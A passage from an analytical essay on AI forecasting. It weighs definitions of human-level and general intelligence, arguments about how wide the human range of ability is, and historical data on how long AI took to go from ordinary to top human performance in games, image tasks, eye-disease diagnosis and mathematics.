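The third step is a good answer to the claim that AI must be perfect before it counts as intelligent. It works less well for gaps that people don't have. A surgeon who can't read Finnish could learn it, but an AI system that proves new theorems and miscounts the objects in a photograph lacks an ability that nearly every adult has. The fact that no person can do everything doesn't obviously excuse that kind of gap. Chen and colleagues would answer that intelligence need not follow the human pattern, and that people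 also have odd blind spots, including false memories and visual illusions.

The essay's initial definition is also ambiguous. A reader responding to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes it as a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". If "a human" means one typical adult, the list of tasks is fairly short and consists mostly of things that everyone can do. If it means anything that some human can do, the list includes the work of every specialist alive, and no individual comes close to doing all of it. The argument depends on the standard of one person, but its most impressive evidence, such as olympiad medals, comes from tasks that few people can do.

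Chen and colleagues say it is an "anthropocentric bias" to require a system to move or act physically, and point out that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent. Another reader of their essay, Daniel Story, replies that they had defined AGI by what humans can do, which includes controlling a body. A definition based on human abilities needs a reason for excluding this one.

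### Performance on tests and intelligence

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that Chen and colleagues have changed the meaning of AGI. They say the term originally referred to flexible, reliable competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that a high score on a fixed set of tests is not enough. A blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), similarly complains that Chen and colleagues' essay slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same.

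Quattrociocchi and colleagues give several reasons to distrust test scores. Companies can train models on a test or on material very like it. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman was reported to have passed the Turing test years ago by using conversational tricks on gullible judges. They cite 2023 studies suggesting that AI could reliably do only a small part of most people's jobs. They also discount the mathematical problems that AI had solved by early 2026, arguing that some had stayed open because they were obscure rather than deep.

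Some of this evidence is now out of date. GPT-6 Astra helped to prove a bound on the gap between primes. This is one of the best-known subjects in number theory, so obscurity can't explain why mathematicians had not already found the bound. The best models now also play the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 more efficiently than the median person.

The evidence about jobs has changed too. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. By late 2025, models succeeded at more than 70% of tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. The researchers had selected tasks that language models could attempt, so the figure doesn't cover whole jobs. It also doesn't show how models would do on long office projects, where errors accumulate. A system that gets each step right 95%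 of the time will complete a 20-step project without an error only 36% of the time, unless someone corrects its mistakes.

The objection that has held up best is about how a system reaches its answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two groups' final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings. A test that recorded only the final ratings would have missed this difference, which could matter a great deal when rating a new kind of source.

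The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues in the Daily Nous discussion that an enormous table listing a good reply to every possible message could, in principle, pass any written test, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. When a person gives good answers, part of our evidence that they are intelligent is that a human brain produced those answers. In Maudlin's comparison, a quick look is normally enough to recognise an apple, but not in a shop known to stock convincing fakes.

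This is a serious problem for the fourth step of Chen and colleagues' argument, because we can infer much less about a machine's other abilities from a good result on one task than we can about a person's. But Maudlin's table shows only that good answers alone can't prove intelligence, not that current models lack it. The comparison with a table of stored replies becomes less plausible as models succeed at more tasks that nobody prepared them for.

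### Is one person the right comparison?

Some critics reject the individual as a yardstick. In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, the linguist Rodriguez Louro and the biologist Rodger (2026) argue that human intelligence is mainly collective. Scientists rely on shared methods, peer review and institutions, and everyone relies on languages that earlier generations developed. Groups can also outperform their most capable members. They conclude that an AI system that beats one person at an exam has not surpassed human intelligence.

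Individual achievements depend on other people. For example, when eminent life scientists died, even their established co-authors produced less. But if "human level" meant the level of humanity working together, no human being would have reached it. The collective standard makes more sense for a forecast that AI will replace the whole scientific community than for one that it will replace a scientist.

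Rodriguez Louro and Rodger also say that AI systems process information in isolation and do not cooperate. This is truer of a single chatbot than of the teams of AI agents that companies now use, which divide up work and check one another's results. Language models learn from text that millions of people wrote, so they benefit from some of the same collective knowledge as a student in a library.

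### Are people general at all?

Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence, and set aside the view that nobody does. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defends that view in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021), where he calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. By this definition, people lack general intelligence if a machine can learn even one task that no person can.

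He gives many candidates, such as estimating what a person's face looks like from a recording of their voice. One example comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain, and neighbouring fibres carry neighbouring parts of the image. Suppose a surgeon fitted a baby with a device that scrambled the fibres in a fixed, random order. All the information would still arrive, but LeCun is confident that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain's visual system relies on neighbouring signals coming from neighbouring parts of the image.

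That is a thought experiment, but psychologists have measured some human limits directly. People are good at finding a short route that visits every point on a map. They are much worse at finding the longest route, and do less well than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. The two problems look almost identical, but people are presumably better at the first because they have needed short routes far more often.

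Under Yampolskiy's definition of AGI, a system with every human ability would still fall short of AGI, and an AGI would already be superintelligent. Human-level AI and AGI are therefore different things by his definition, but most forecasters use "general" more weakly, to mean roughly as broad as a person.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) also argues that people are specialists. Evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed, such as walking, seeing and handling objects, and we overlook our weakness at other tasks because we rarely attempt them. The paper's main example is Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player ever, whom ordinary computer programs beat easily. The argument is that he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

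Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a human brain could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

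Both sides can be right, because Hassabis and Musk describe an idealised person with unlimited resources, while Goldfeder and colleagues describe a real one. The chess example matters more for forecasting than the dispute over the word "general". The best human performance is the limit of what people have managed so far, and going past it may not be especially difficult for a machine.

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important they do and can also do useful things they can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. Measuring learning speed doesn't require choosing between the ordinary adult and the expert, but applying the definition still requires someone to decide which human performance the system must exceed.

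### Can AI and people share one scale?

Even if people agree on whom to compare AI with, it may be impossible to say whether an AI system as a whole is more or less intelligent than that person. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject what they call the linear model, in which AI climbs a single scale from narrow ability, through human level, to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are countless goals and environments, and no correct way to decide how much each counts.

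Whether an AI outperforms a human expert can depend on how the tests are weighted, as two of Astra's results show. Astra scored 96.0 on graduate-level science questions, where specialists average about 70, and 82.7 at counting objects in pictures, where people scored 94.0. A scientist with both human scores would trail Astra by 82 to 89 if the two tests counted equally, but would lead if counting made up more than about 70% of the total. The results don't establish which weighting to use, and a point on one test has no fixed value in points on the other. Adding more tests wouldn't solve this, because each would need a weight too.

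Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange" intelligence because it combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. They argue that a ridiculous mistake doesn't show that a system lacks great ability elsewhere, just as optical illusions don't show that people are stupid. They also argue that a system with a high IQ score may lack the other abilities that usually accompany such a score in people.

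Their account also implies that AI need not go through a stage of resembling an ordinary person. Susan Schneider, the philosopher whose work they build on, warns that anyone waiting for that stage to signal that superintelligence is near could be caught off guard.

The list of ordinary tasks that AI does worse than people is changing quickly. It no longer includes unfamiliar puzzle games, but it still includes everyday vision tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture.

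Definitions differ on whether human-level AI must be able to handle physical objects. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested testing whether a machine could enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee, which most adults can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out physical work, so a system could meet it without being able to make coffee. AI Impacts' definition covers every task, so a machine would have to make coffee better and more cheaply than a café worker.

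Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection is much weaker if AI eventually beats people at everything on an agreed list, because it would then be ahead however the tasks were weighted. As long as AI is ahead on some tasks and behind on others, there is no single date when it reaches "human level", and forecasters need to specify both the task and the person it is compared with.

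## Is the step from an ordinary mind to a genius a small one?

If AI reached the level of an ordinary person and that of a leading expert at about the same time, it would hardly matter which one "human-level" meant. Many people who expect this rely on an argument that Yudkowsky made in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He wrote that people usually picture intelligence as a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. He drew a much longer line, where a mouse and a chimpanzee come first, the village idiot and Einstein are almost side by side, and most of the line lies beyond Einstein.

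Yudkowsky thinks the step is small because all human brains share nearly the same design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he compares any genetic differences between them to "engine tweaks". He thinks a chimpanzee's brain is much further from either. He also thinks evolution left much room for improvement. People evolved to hunt deer and argue over how to share the meat, and most need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

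When Yudkowsky showed his diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be far off to the right. This astonished Yudkowsky, who reserved the right-hand end for something like a planet-sized computer. He admitted that he had taken such examples from science fiction, which is not evidence.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a much larger audience in a 2015 TED talk, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge excerpted. He described AI reaching the level of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then the village idiot, each after years of hard work, and moving beyond the physicist Edward Witten "a few moments later".

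### Three separate claims

People who use this argument often run three claims together:

- Minds far more capable than any human are possible.
- The least and most able people differ only slightly in what they can do.
- An AI that matches the least able people will soon overtake the most able.

The existence of much more capable minds doesn't imply that AI will overtake the best people quickly. Suppose the village idiot scores 100 on some scale, Einstein scores 200 and the best possible machine scores a million. The human range is then only a ten-thousandth of the whole scale, but an AI that gains five points a year still takes 20 years to cross it:

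crossing time = width of the human range / speed of progress

The formula doesn't include the best possible machine's score, so the AI would still take 20 years if that score were a billion instead of a million.

If the range from ordinary minds to geniuses is narrow, an AI is more likely to cross it quickly. Progress could still slow down within that range, for instance because developers who train an AI on human examples have far more ordinary work to use than brilliant work. An AI could also cross a wide range quickly if it began to speed up its own development.

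Bostrom makes a more cautious comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Brundage's *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), Bostrom suggests that the village idiot is probably closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence. Someone could accept this and still expect AI to take decades to get from the village idiot to Einstein. Bostrom has other reasons for taking a rapid rise seriously, including how easily software can be copied, edited and given more memory, but he doesn't rule out a slow one.

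Some researchers doubt that intelligence can go far beyond the human level. Brundage quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who suggested in 2015 that progress in AI might stall because the complexity of problems grows exponentially. Bengio thought the same limit might explain why whales and elephants, whose brains are bigger than ours, are not superintelligent. AI's recent results in mathematics show that it is possible to surpass the best people, but not by how much.

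### Small on which scale?

Yudkowsky's diagram has no units. Anna Salamon, commenting on the original post at the blog Overcoming Bias, pointed out that the diagram could show either how much effort it takes to design each mind or how much each mind can accomplish. She thought it obvious that people are close together in design effort, because the genetic differences between chimpanzees and humans took immensely longer to evolve than the differences among humans. She thought it less obvious that people are close together in what they can accomplish.

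Yudkowsky called this a fair point, though he doubted that the two scales would differ as much as his readers supposed. He objected that a biased choice of accomplishment can create any gap one likes. If the measure were how many times someone has invented general relativity, Einstein would score one and everyone else zero, even if a thousand other physicists had been almost as able.

Accomplishments also depend on circumstances. Yudkowsky imagined two clones of Einstein with the same education up to age 23. One then goes to an asylum while the other is free to do physics, and only the second becomes famous. Yudkowsky wanted his scale to measure whatever in the mind produces accomplishments.

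Nobody can measure the size of this step directly. Suppose Einstein's work was worth 1,000 times as much as an ordinary physicist's. One writer might give Einstein 110 units of ability and the ordinary physicist 100, with each extra unit doubling the value of a physicist's work. Another might give Einstein about 1,000 units and the ordinary physicist one, with value proportional to ability. The first writer describes a small gap in ability and the second an enormous one, but both predict the same difference in the value of the two physicists' work.

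Brain anatomy doesn't settle whether the step is small. Another reader of the post observed that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so judging by shared parts would make a mouse close to Einstein too. Chimpanzees share well over 90% of their DNA with us and have most of the same brain structures, yet they can't do algebra or build cities. If fairly small changes in a brain can make that much difference, it is hard to be confident that the even smaller differences between people have small effects.

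Yudkowsky's essay adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell Einstein from the village idiot. But that may only show the chimpanzee's limits. His own short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) makes a similar point about chess. A small-town player called Mr Humman gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master. The master beats him while editing an essay and playing two other games, but Humman puts the result down largely to luck because he isn't good enough to see how much better the master is.

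The story also defends ranking players on a single scale. If one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, the first will usually beat the third, so one number per player can predict results even though players have different strengths. This works well for chess but is much less reliable for comparing AI with people across many tasks, because AI's strengths and weaknesses don't follow the human pattern.

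### How far apart people are on real tasks

AI Impacts disputes the claim that people differ only slightly in performance. It argues that on most tasks, human ability ranges from nothing to the world's best, with no obvious gap in between. A person in a coma can't recognise a cat, for example, and some conscious people do only slightly better. AI Impacts leaves open how far intelligence can rise above the human level.

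The differences between mediocre and excellent performers are also large. In one year's Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for university students, about a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. Most of the zero scorers were presumably better at mathematics than the average adult. Physical abilities also vary widely, although human bodies share nearly the same design. AI Impacts reports that the fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile.

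AI Impacts suggests from such figures that the gap between mediocre ability and genius may be many times larger than the gap between no ability and mediocre ability. If a mediocre programmer produces one unit of work a day and the best produces ten, the gap below the mediocre programmer is one unit and the gap above is nine. This conclusion depends on measuring gaps by subtraction. If they are measured by ratios, the gap above the mediocre programmer is a factor of ten and the gap below is infinite.

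The measure a forecaster should use depends on how AI improves. The table shows how long an AI would take to reach each programmer's level under two simple assumptions.

| How the AI improves | Years to match the mediocre programmer | Further years to match the best |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at zero and gains 0.1 units a year | 10 | 90 |
| Starts at 0.001 units and doubles every year | 10 | 3.3 |

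Suppose the best programmers are ten times as good as mediocre ones, and an AI takes ten years to become a mediocre programmer. It then needs another 90 years to match the best if it improves by a fixed amount each year, but only 3.3 years if its ability doubles each year. Even precise measurements of human programmers wouldn't show which assumption is right.

### Why people would differ anyway

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argues that even if people with very similar brains differ greatly in intelligence, it doesn't follow that tiny changes might make a dull AI brilliant. The smartest people may just be better copies of the same design everyone else has, rather than products of a better design.

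Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, asks the reader to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look alike. Some can reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl, but a slow one may be an excellent rocket car with a broken fuel tank. A mechanic could fix it in an afternoon, while getting from the first motor cars to a rocket car took an enormous amount of design work. So an amateur whose homemade car is slower than any of them can't infer from their similarity that his own car will soon be fast too.

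Genetics gives a reason to expect many such "broken parts" in people. AI Impacts' argument has four steps:

1. Every generation is born with new genetic mutations. Most of those that affect how well the brain works make it worse.
2. Natural selection removes harmful mutations, but slowly. Someone with a slightly harmful mutation has only slightly fewer surviving children on average, so the mutation can last for many generations.
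3. The number of harmful mutations in the population settles at the level where selection removes them as fast as new ones appear.
4. People inherit different numbers and combinations of these mutations, so they differ in ability.

A standard model from population genetics shows how this works. If each child has U new harmful mutations on average, and each mutation reduces the expected number of surviving children by a fraction s, then

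average number of harmful mutations per person = U / s

Suppose that each child has one new harmful mutation and that each mutation reduces its carrier's number of surviving children by 1%. The average person then carries 1/0.01 = 100 such mutations. In the simplest version of the model, the standard deviation is the square root of the average, or 10, so about two-thirds of people carry between 90 and 110. The numbers are only an illustration, but in this model people would differ just as much whether it were easy or nearly impossible for an engineer to design a better brain.

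It is a mistake to judge how hard it is to improve a mind from the differences between people, because removing a random part often makes a machine worse, but adding one rarely makes it better. Grace points out that a dead person's brain can be very similar to a living person's. AI surpassed the abilities of a dead person long ago, but nobody took this as a sign that it would soon surpass those of living people.

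The argument doesn't require mutations to explain all the differences between people. Malnutrition, disease and poor schooling can also lower performance, and their effects aren't evidence of how hard it is to design a better brain. Grace allows some inference from human variation if we are unsure of its causes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that mutations alone would make people differ as much as they do. Then seeing those differences can at most double the odds that minds are easy to improve, because there was at least a 50% chance of seeing them even if minds are hard to improve.

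She adds that human variation would be a better guide to AI progress if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a small improvement. In a car, at least, there is no such link. A missing bolt can stop the engine, but knowing this doesn't help anyone design a faster one.

### Alexander's attempts to reconcile the two pictures

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he read AI Impacts' evidence that computers had taken decades to go from mediocre to champion level at several games. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, he tried to explain how human ability could vary so widely when human brains are so similar.

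He first considered harmful mutations, which could explain why people differ. But he thought they left the main puzzle unsolved, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed immeasurably larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

Another possibility was that human brains are powerful but badly suited to tasks like chess. The brain effortlessly does the very complicated calculations needed to catch a ball, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. Alexander compared this to a girl whose parents have blocked everything on her $5,000 gaming computer except the building game Minecraft. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, but it can do only a few sums a second, however fast the computer is. A poor chess player may be using the brain in a similarly roundabout way, while a grandmaster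 has found a way to use more of its real power. On this view, the worst players are near the lowest possible level of chess despite having brains almost as powerful as a grandmaster's.

Alexander offered driving as a counterexample to this theory. Recognising objects and steering around them is much closer to what brains evolved to do, so the theory predicts that people will be closely matched at it. But in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to him to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best, which suggested that drivers vary widely too. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because drunk or untrained drivers are bad for reasons that have little to do with the general power of their brains.

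Alexander also considered whether AI might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. A self-driving car has faster reflexes than a person and doesn't get lost, but it may cope badly with ice or an animal running into the road. Its average performance could then fall within the human range even if none of its separate abilities did. He found it surprising that the average would fall there so often. One of his readers suggested that people arrange contests between humans and computers only when both have a chance of winning, which rules out tasks like adding up a spreadsheet.

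He thought the best explanation was that humans are so far ahead of other animals that even the differences between people are enormous. He imagined a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Starting from zero and gaining four points a year, an AI project would match a chimpanzee after five years and the village idiot after 12.5, but would need another 37.5 years to match Einstein. He had used a similar invented scale in *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) to illustrate gradual progress.

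The idea seemed strange to Alexander, but he pointed out that two subspecies of blue whale differ more in size than a bacterium and an elephant do. Humans might be to intelligence what whales are to size. The comparison shows that such a pattern is possible in nature, but we can't check whether intelligence follows it, because intelligence has no unit like the kilogram. Alexander invented his scores, and the conclusion that AI will take a long time to cross the human range follows directly from them.

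He also saw that this explanation could support a forecast of much faster progress. If evolution made humans so much more intelligent than their ancestors in only a few million years, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design is in place. He compared it to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen. In 2017 he thought this didn't match experience, since every improvement in a chess program or self-driving car seemed to take a lot of work. The comparison looks better now that developers have made language models much more capable, partly by training them with more computing power.

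### Is Carlsen's lead mostly practice?

Magnus Carlsen is so much better at chess than an ordinary adult that the two can hardly play a meaningful game. Matthew Barnett argued in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* (2019) that such examples confuse competence with the ability to learn. Carlsen has played for several hours a day since he was five, and Barnett has hardly played at all. It would be fairer to compare Carlsen with people who have practised as much, and Barnett expected that gap to be much smaller.

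Barnett took the distinction from the engineer Eric Drexler, who observed that we call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. Barnett's hypothesis is that people with the same background and motivation learn new tasks at roughly the same rate. He also considers a stronger version, in which most people could learn almost anything that the most capable people can. A mouse could never learn chess, and no human could learn to play it in 90 dimensions.

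Specialisation surely explains much of the gap between Carlsen and a typical adult, but it can't easily explain why he beats other professionals who have played since childhood. Similarly, among very able Americans with the same highest degree, those with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to earn patents or publish scientific papers. Barnett accepts that differences in learning ability remain, and attributes them to the kind of "broken parts" that Grace describes.

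Small differences in several basic abilities can also multiply into a large difference in performance, as in Shockley's model of research output. So even if people differ as little in each ability as Wechsler believed, their achievements could still differ greatly.

Yudkowsky used a thought experiment to argue that careers make people seem more different than they are. Suppose a virus killed so many people with high IQs that the IQ distribution shifted down by one standard deviation. The next generation would still have physicists, he argued, and some would be people who would otherwise have managed a fast-food restaurant. Teachers would call them bright from an early age, and they would come to see themselves that way.

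He is probably right that universities would fill their physics posts, but the new physicists might not make the same discoveries. On a normal curve, people at today's +4 SDs would be as rare as people at +5 SDs are now, which is about 110 times rarer than they are today. Physics might continue much as before if it depends mainly on the total effort of competent people, but it might slow down a lot if it depends on a few exceptional ones.

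Barnett said he was unsure whether the distinction between learning and competence should change anyone's view of how gradually AI will advance. If experts are mainly people who have practised, an AI could close the gap quickly by practising faster than any person can. But Barnett reports that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, took about 100 million games to reach the level of the champion Lee Sedol, who had played about 50,000. The program therefore learned about 2,000 times less from each game. It still won because a computer can play millions of games against itself. Learning so little from each attempt would be a much greater handicap in work where an attempt takes months, such as testing a drug on patients.

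### What similar brains can and can't tell us

Evolution produced ordinary people and geniuses with nearly the same brain parts, which is good evidence that a brain doesn't need a radically new design to reach Einstein's level. If developers built an AI that learned and reasoned like an ordinary person, there would be little reason to expect them to need another great discovery to make it match a genius.

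It is much harder to know whether a mediocre AI has an excellent design with a fault, like the rocket car with the broken fuel tank, or is already working as well as its design allows. If it has a fault, a programmer who found a serious error in the training software might improve it dramatically in an afternoon. Otherwise, the next improvement could take years of research. We couldn't tell which is true from the AI's test score or by comparing it with human brains.

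AI Impacts suggests that we could learn more from human variation if we knew what caused it. For example, evidence that people become much smarter when their brains spend more energy on thinking would suggest that larger or longer-running AI systems would be much smarter too. Developers can test this directly by giving an AI more computing power and measuring how much it improves. The time AI has taken to go from ordinary to outstanding performance is also better evidence of how quickly it can do so than any comparison of brains. In 2025, Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had underestimated the distance between the two levels.

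## How long has AI taken to go from ordinary to best human performance?

To measure how long AI took to cross the human range on a task, a researcher chooses a lower human level and an upper one, then finds the first system to reach each:

crossing time = date AI first reaches the top human level − date AI first reaches the ordinary level

The answer depends heavily on which levels of performance count as ordinary and best. Chess has the best records because its ratings put people and programs on one scale. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) covers the 49 years from 1957, when a program played at a rating of about 800, like a human beginner, to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902, higher than any person's best rating.

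Someone who stopped the clock when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 would get 40 years, although winning one match doesn't prove that Deep Blue was the better player overall. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses a yearly list that begins in 1984 with a small computer rated 1631, a little above an ordinary club player. By 2005 the best program on the list had passed the best humans, which gives a crossing of only 21 years. (The list covers programs for personal computers, and some larger machines were already stronger in 1984.)

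Over the 49 years, programs gained about 43 rating points a year. From 2006 to 2020 they gained about 47 a year, so their rate of progress changed little when they passed the best human. The comparison with people is approximate because programs earn most of their ratings by playing other programs.

### Games, photographs and eye disease

AI Impacts and its researchers have dated crossings for other tasks in the same way.

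| Task | First attempt | Beginner or ordinary level | Top human level | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Checkers | 1951 | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | 1968 | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 1998 | 2018 (a leading professional) | about 21 |
| Naming objects in photographs | by 1998 | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | 1996 | 1996 (already near expert level) | 2016 | 20 |

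Older estimates by AI Impacts, which used slightly different endpoints, were about 40 years for both chess and checkers and about 25 for Go. On the quiz show Jeopardy!, IBM's Watson took two or three years to go from the level of a weaker champion to beating Ken Jennings in 2011. Nobody measured how long AI took to reach that weaker champion's level, but AI Impacts guessed that the whole range would have taken at least a decade.

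The evidence for the starting dates is often weak, because early programs rarely played rated games. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, bases the claim that programs had passed beginners by 1987 on informed guesses by a Go programmer and a Go wiki. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, takes the starting date for StarCraft, a real-time war game, from private conversations with people who write programs for it. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* points out that for some other tasks, researchers have tested machines only against experts, so it is hard to say when the machines passed a beginner.

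The end dates have problems too. Chinook became the world checkers champion in 1994 after six draws with Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) therefore treats the program as close to the best player's level, rather than clearly above it. AI had certainly crossed the human range by 2007, when researchers worked out how to play without ever losing.

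The evidence that AI has reached the best human performance at Go is stronger than a single match. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in three games in May 2017, and that October a newer version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Even if the May version could have won only 11% of its games against Ke, the October version should have won about half of its games against him.

In StarCraft, AlphaStar had not reached the best human level when it beat a strong professional in 2018. A year later it ranked in the top 0.15% of 90,000 European players, a group of about 135, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. Many observers complained that it won by controlling its armies faster and more accurately than any person could. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) considers this mostly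 correct. If the task includes only strategy, AI may have taken longer than 21 years to go from ordinary to best human performance.

ImageNet has the fastest crossing in the table and the least demanding endpoints. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) describes a test in which a person or program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows. To set the ordinary level, the researchers and a few friends, five people in all, took the test and got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. The upper level is 94.9%, the score of the better of two people who had practised on a few hundred images. Nobody has spent 20 years training to be the world's best at this task, so the true human range may extend further.

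AI can be slow to cross even a narrow range of human performance, as it was in detecting eye disease. Aysja Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares programs with specialists who look for damage in images of the eye. The specialists caught 82% of cases on average and correctly cleared 95% of healthy eyes. The first program, in 1996, caught more cases (88%) but cleared fewer healthy eyes (84%). A Google system matched the specialists overall in late 2016, with 97.5% and 93.4%. Johnson gives the crossing time as about ten years, but the two dates are 20 years apart. Google's system and the best photograph classifiers both used deep neural networks, which became the main method for this kind of work only after 2012, so much of the 20 years was probably spent waiting for a better method.

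### Years of research and days of training

On most of these tasks, AI spent more time within the human range than below it, contrary to what Yudkowsky's picture of a long line with all humans bunched together suggests. The first complete chess program already played like a beginner, so all 49 years fell within the human range. So did about 38 of the 43 years between the first checkers program and Chinook's title, and at least 30 of the 49 years it took to master Go. Photographs are the only task in the table where AI spent most of the time below the human range, taking at least 14 of the 17 years to reach the level of an untrained person.

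Board games may make the human range look wider than it is. Their rules are simple enough for a programmer to write down, so a program starts with knowledge that a mouse could never acquire. The lower end of the range is also set by someone who has barely practised. At the average pace of 43 points a year, chess programs would have needed about 15 years to go from a rating of 2200, roughly professional level, to the best human rating.

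Katja Grace (2015) argued in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* that general AI would probably also take some time to get from the least demanding jobs to AI research. She reasoned that if each narrow skill moves gradually through the human range, and different skills do so at different times, their combination is unlikely to jump suddenly. She added that general AI might be different, because progress in chess may have come mostly from faster computers, while general AI may depend more on better algorithms or more data.

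Human thinking might also gain more from extra computing power than chess programs do. Chess programs gained 30 to 60 rating points each time their hardware doubled in speed. Grace estimated the gain for brains from the correlation of about one third between brain size and intelligence. One SD of brain size is about 10% of the average, so a doubling is about seven SDs, which would go with a rise of about two SDs in intelligence and perhaps 300 chess points. At that rate, going from a beginner to the world's best player takes about seven doublings, compared with 35 to 69 at the rate for chess programs. Grace called the estimate very rough, recognising that it extends a weak correlation far beyond the brain sizes of real people.

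Crossing times in years also don't show how fast a single system can improve. The October 2017 version of AlphaGo started with random moves and learned entirely by playing against itself. Within three days it was better than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol a year earlier, but researchers had taken more than 30 years to find a method that could do this. A forecaster who thinks developers already have the right method for general AI should therefore expect a much shorter crossing than one who thinks they still have to find it.

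### Mathematics, from school problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is the best recent case because language models have gone from school exercises to famous open problems. In 2021, an OpenAI model was slightly worse than schoolchildren at simple word problems. By March 2023, GPT-4 could solve 92% of the same problem set, according to OpenAI's technical report, so AI probably passed the median adult at this kind of mathematics between those dates.

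In July 2025, according to OpenAI, one of its experimental models scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the model used no tools and that OpenAI had not trained it specifically for the contest. Harmonic, a smaller company, also reached gold that month with a system that wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. ByteDance's system reached silver, according to the Lean project's timeline.

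Unlike Olympiad problems, which have known solutions, research problems may have none that anyone can find. AI's first results on research problems were modest. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported in December 2025 that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human help, using techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry.

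Much more famous problems were solved within a year. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* traces the main steps in 2026. In May an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. This is one of the seven Millennium problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one.

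On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing solutions to or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model, or about one in 11. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, and that nearly all came from one AI agent answering one prompt, but the Navier–Stokes solution had needed a large group of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

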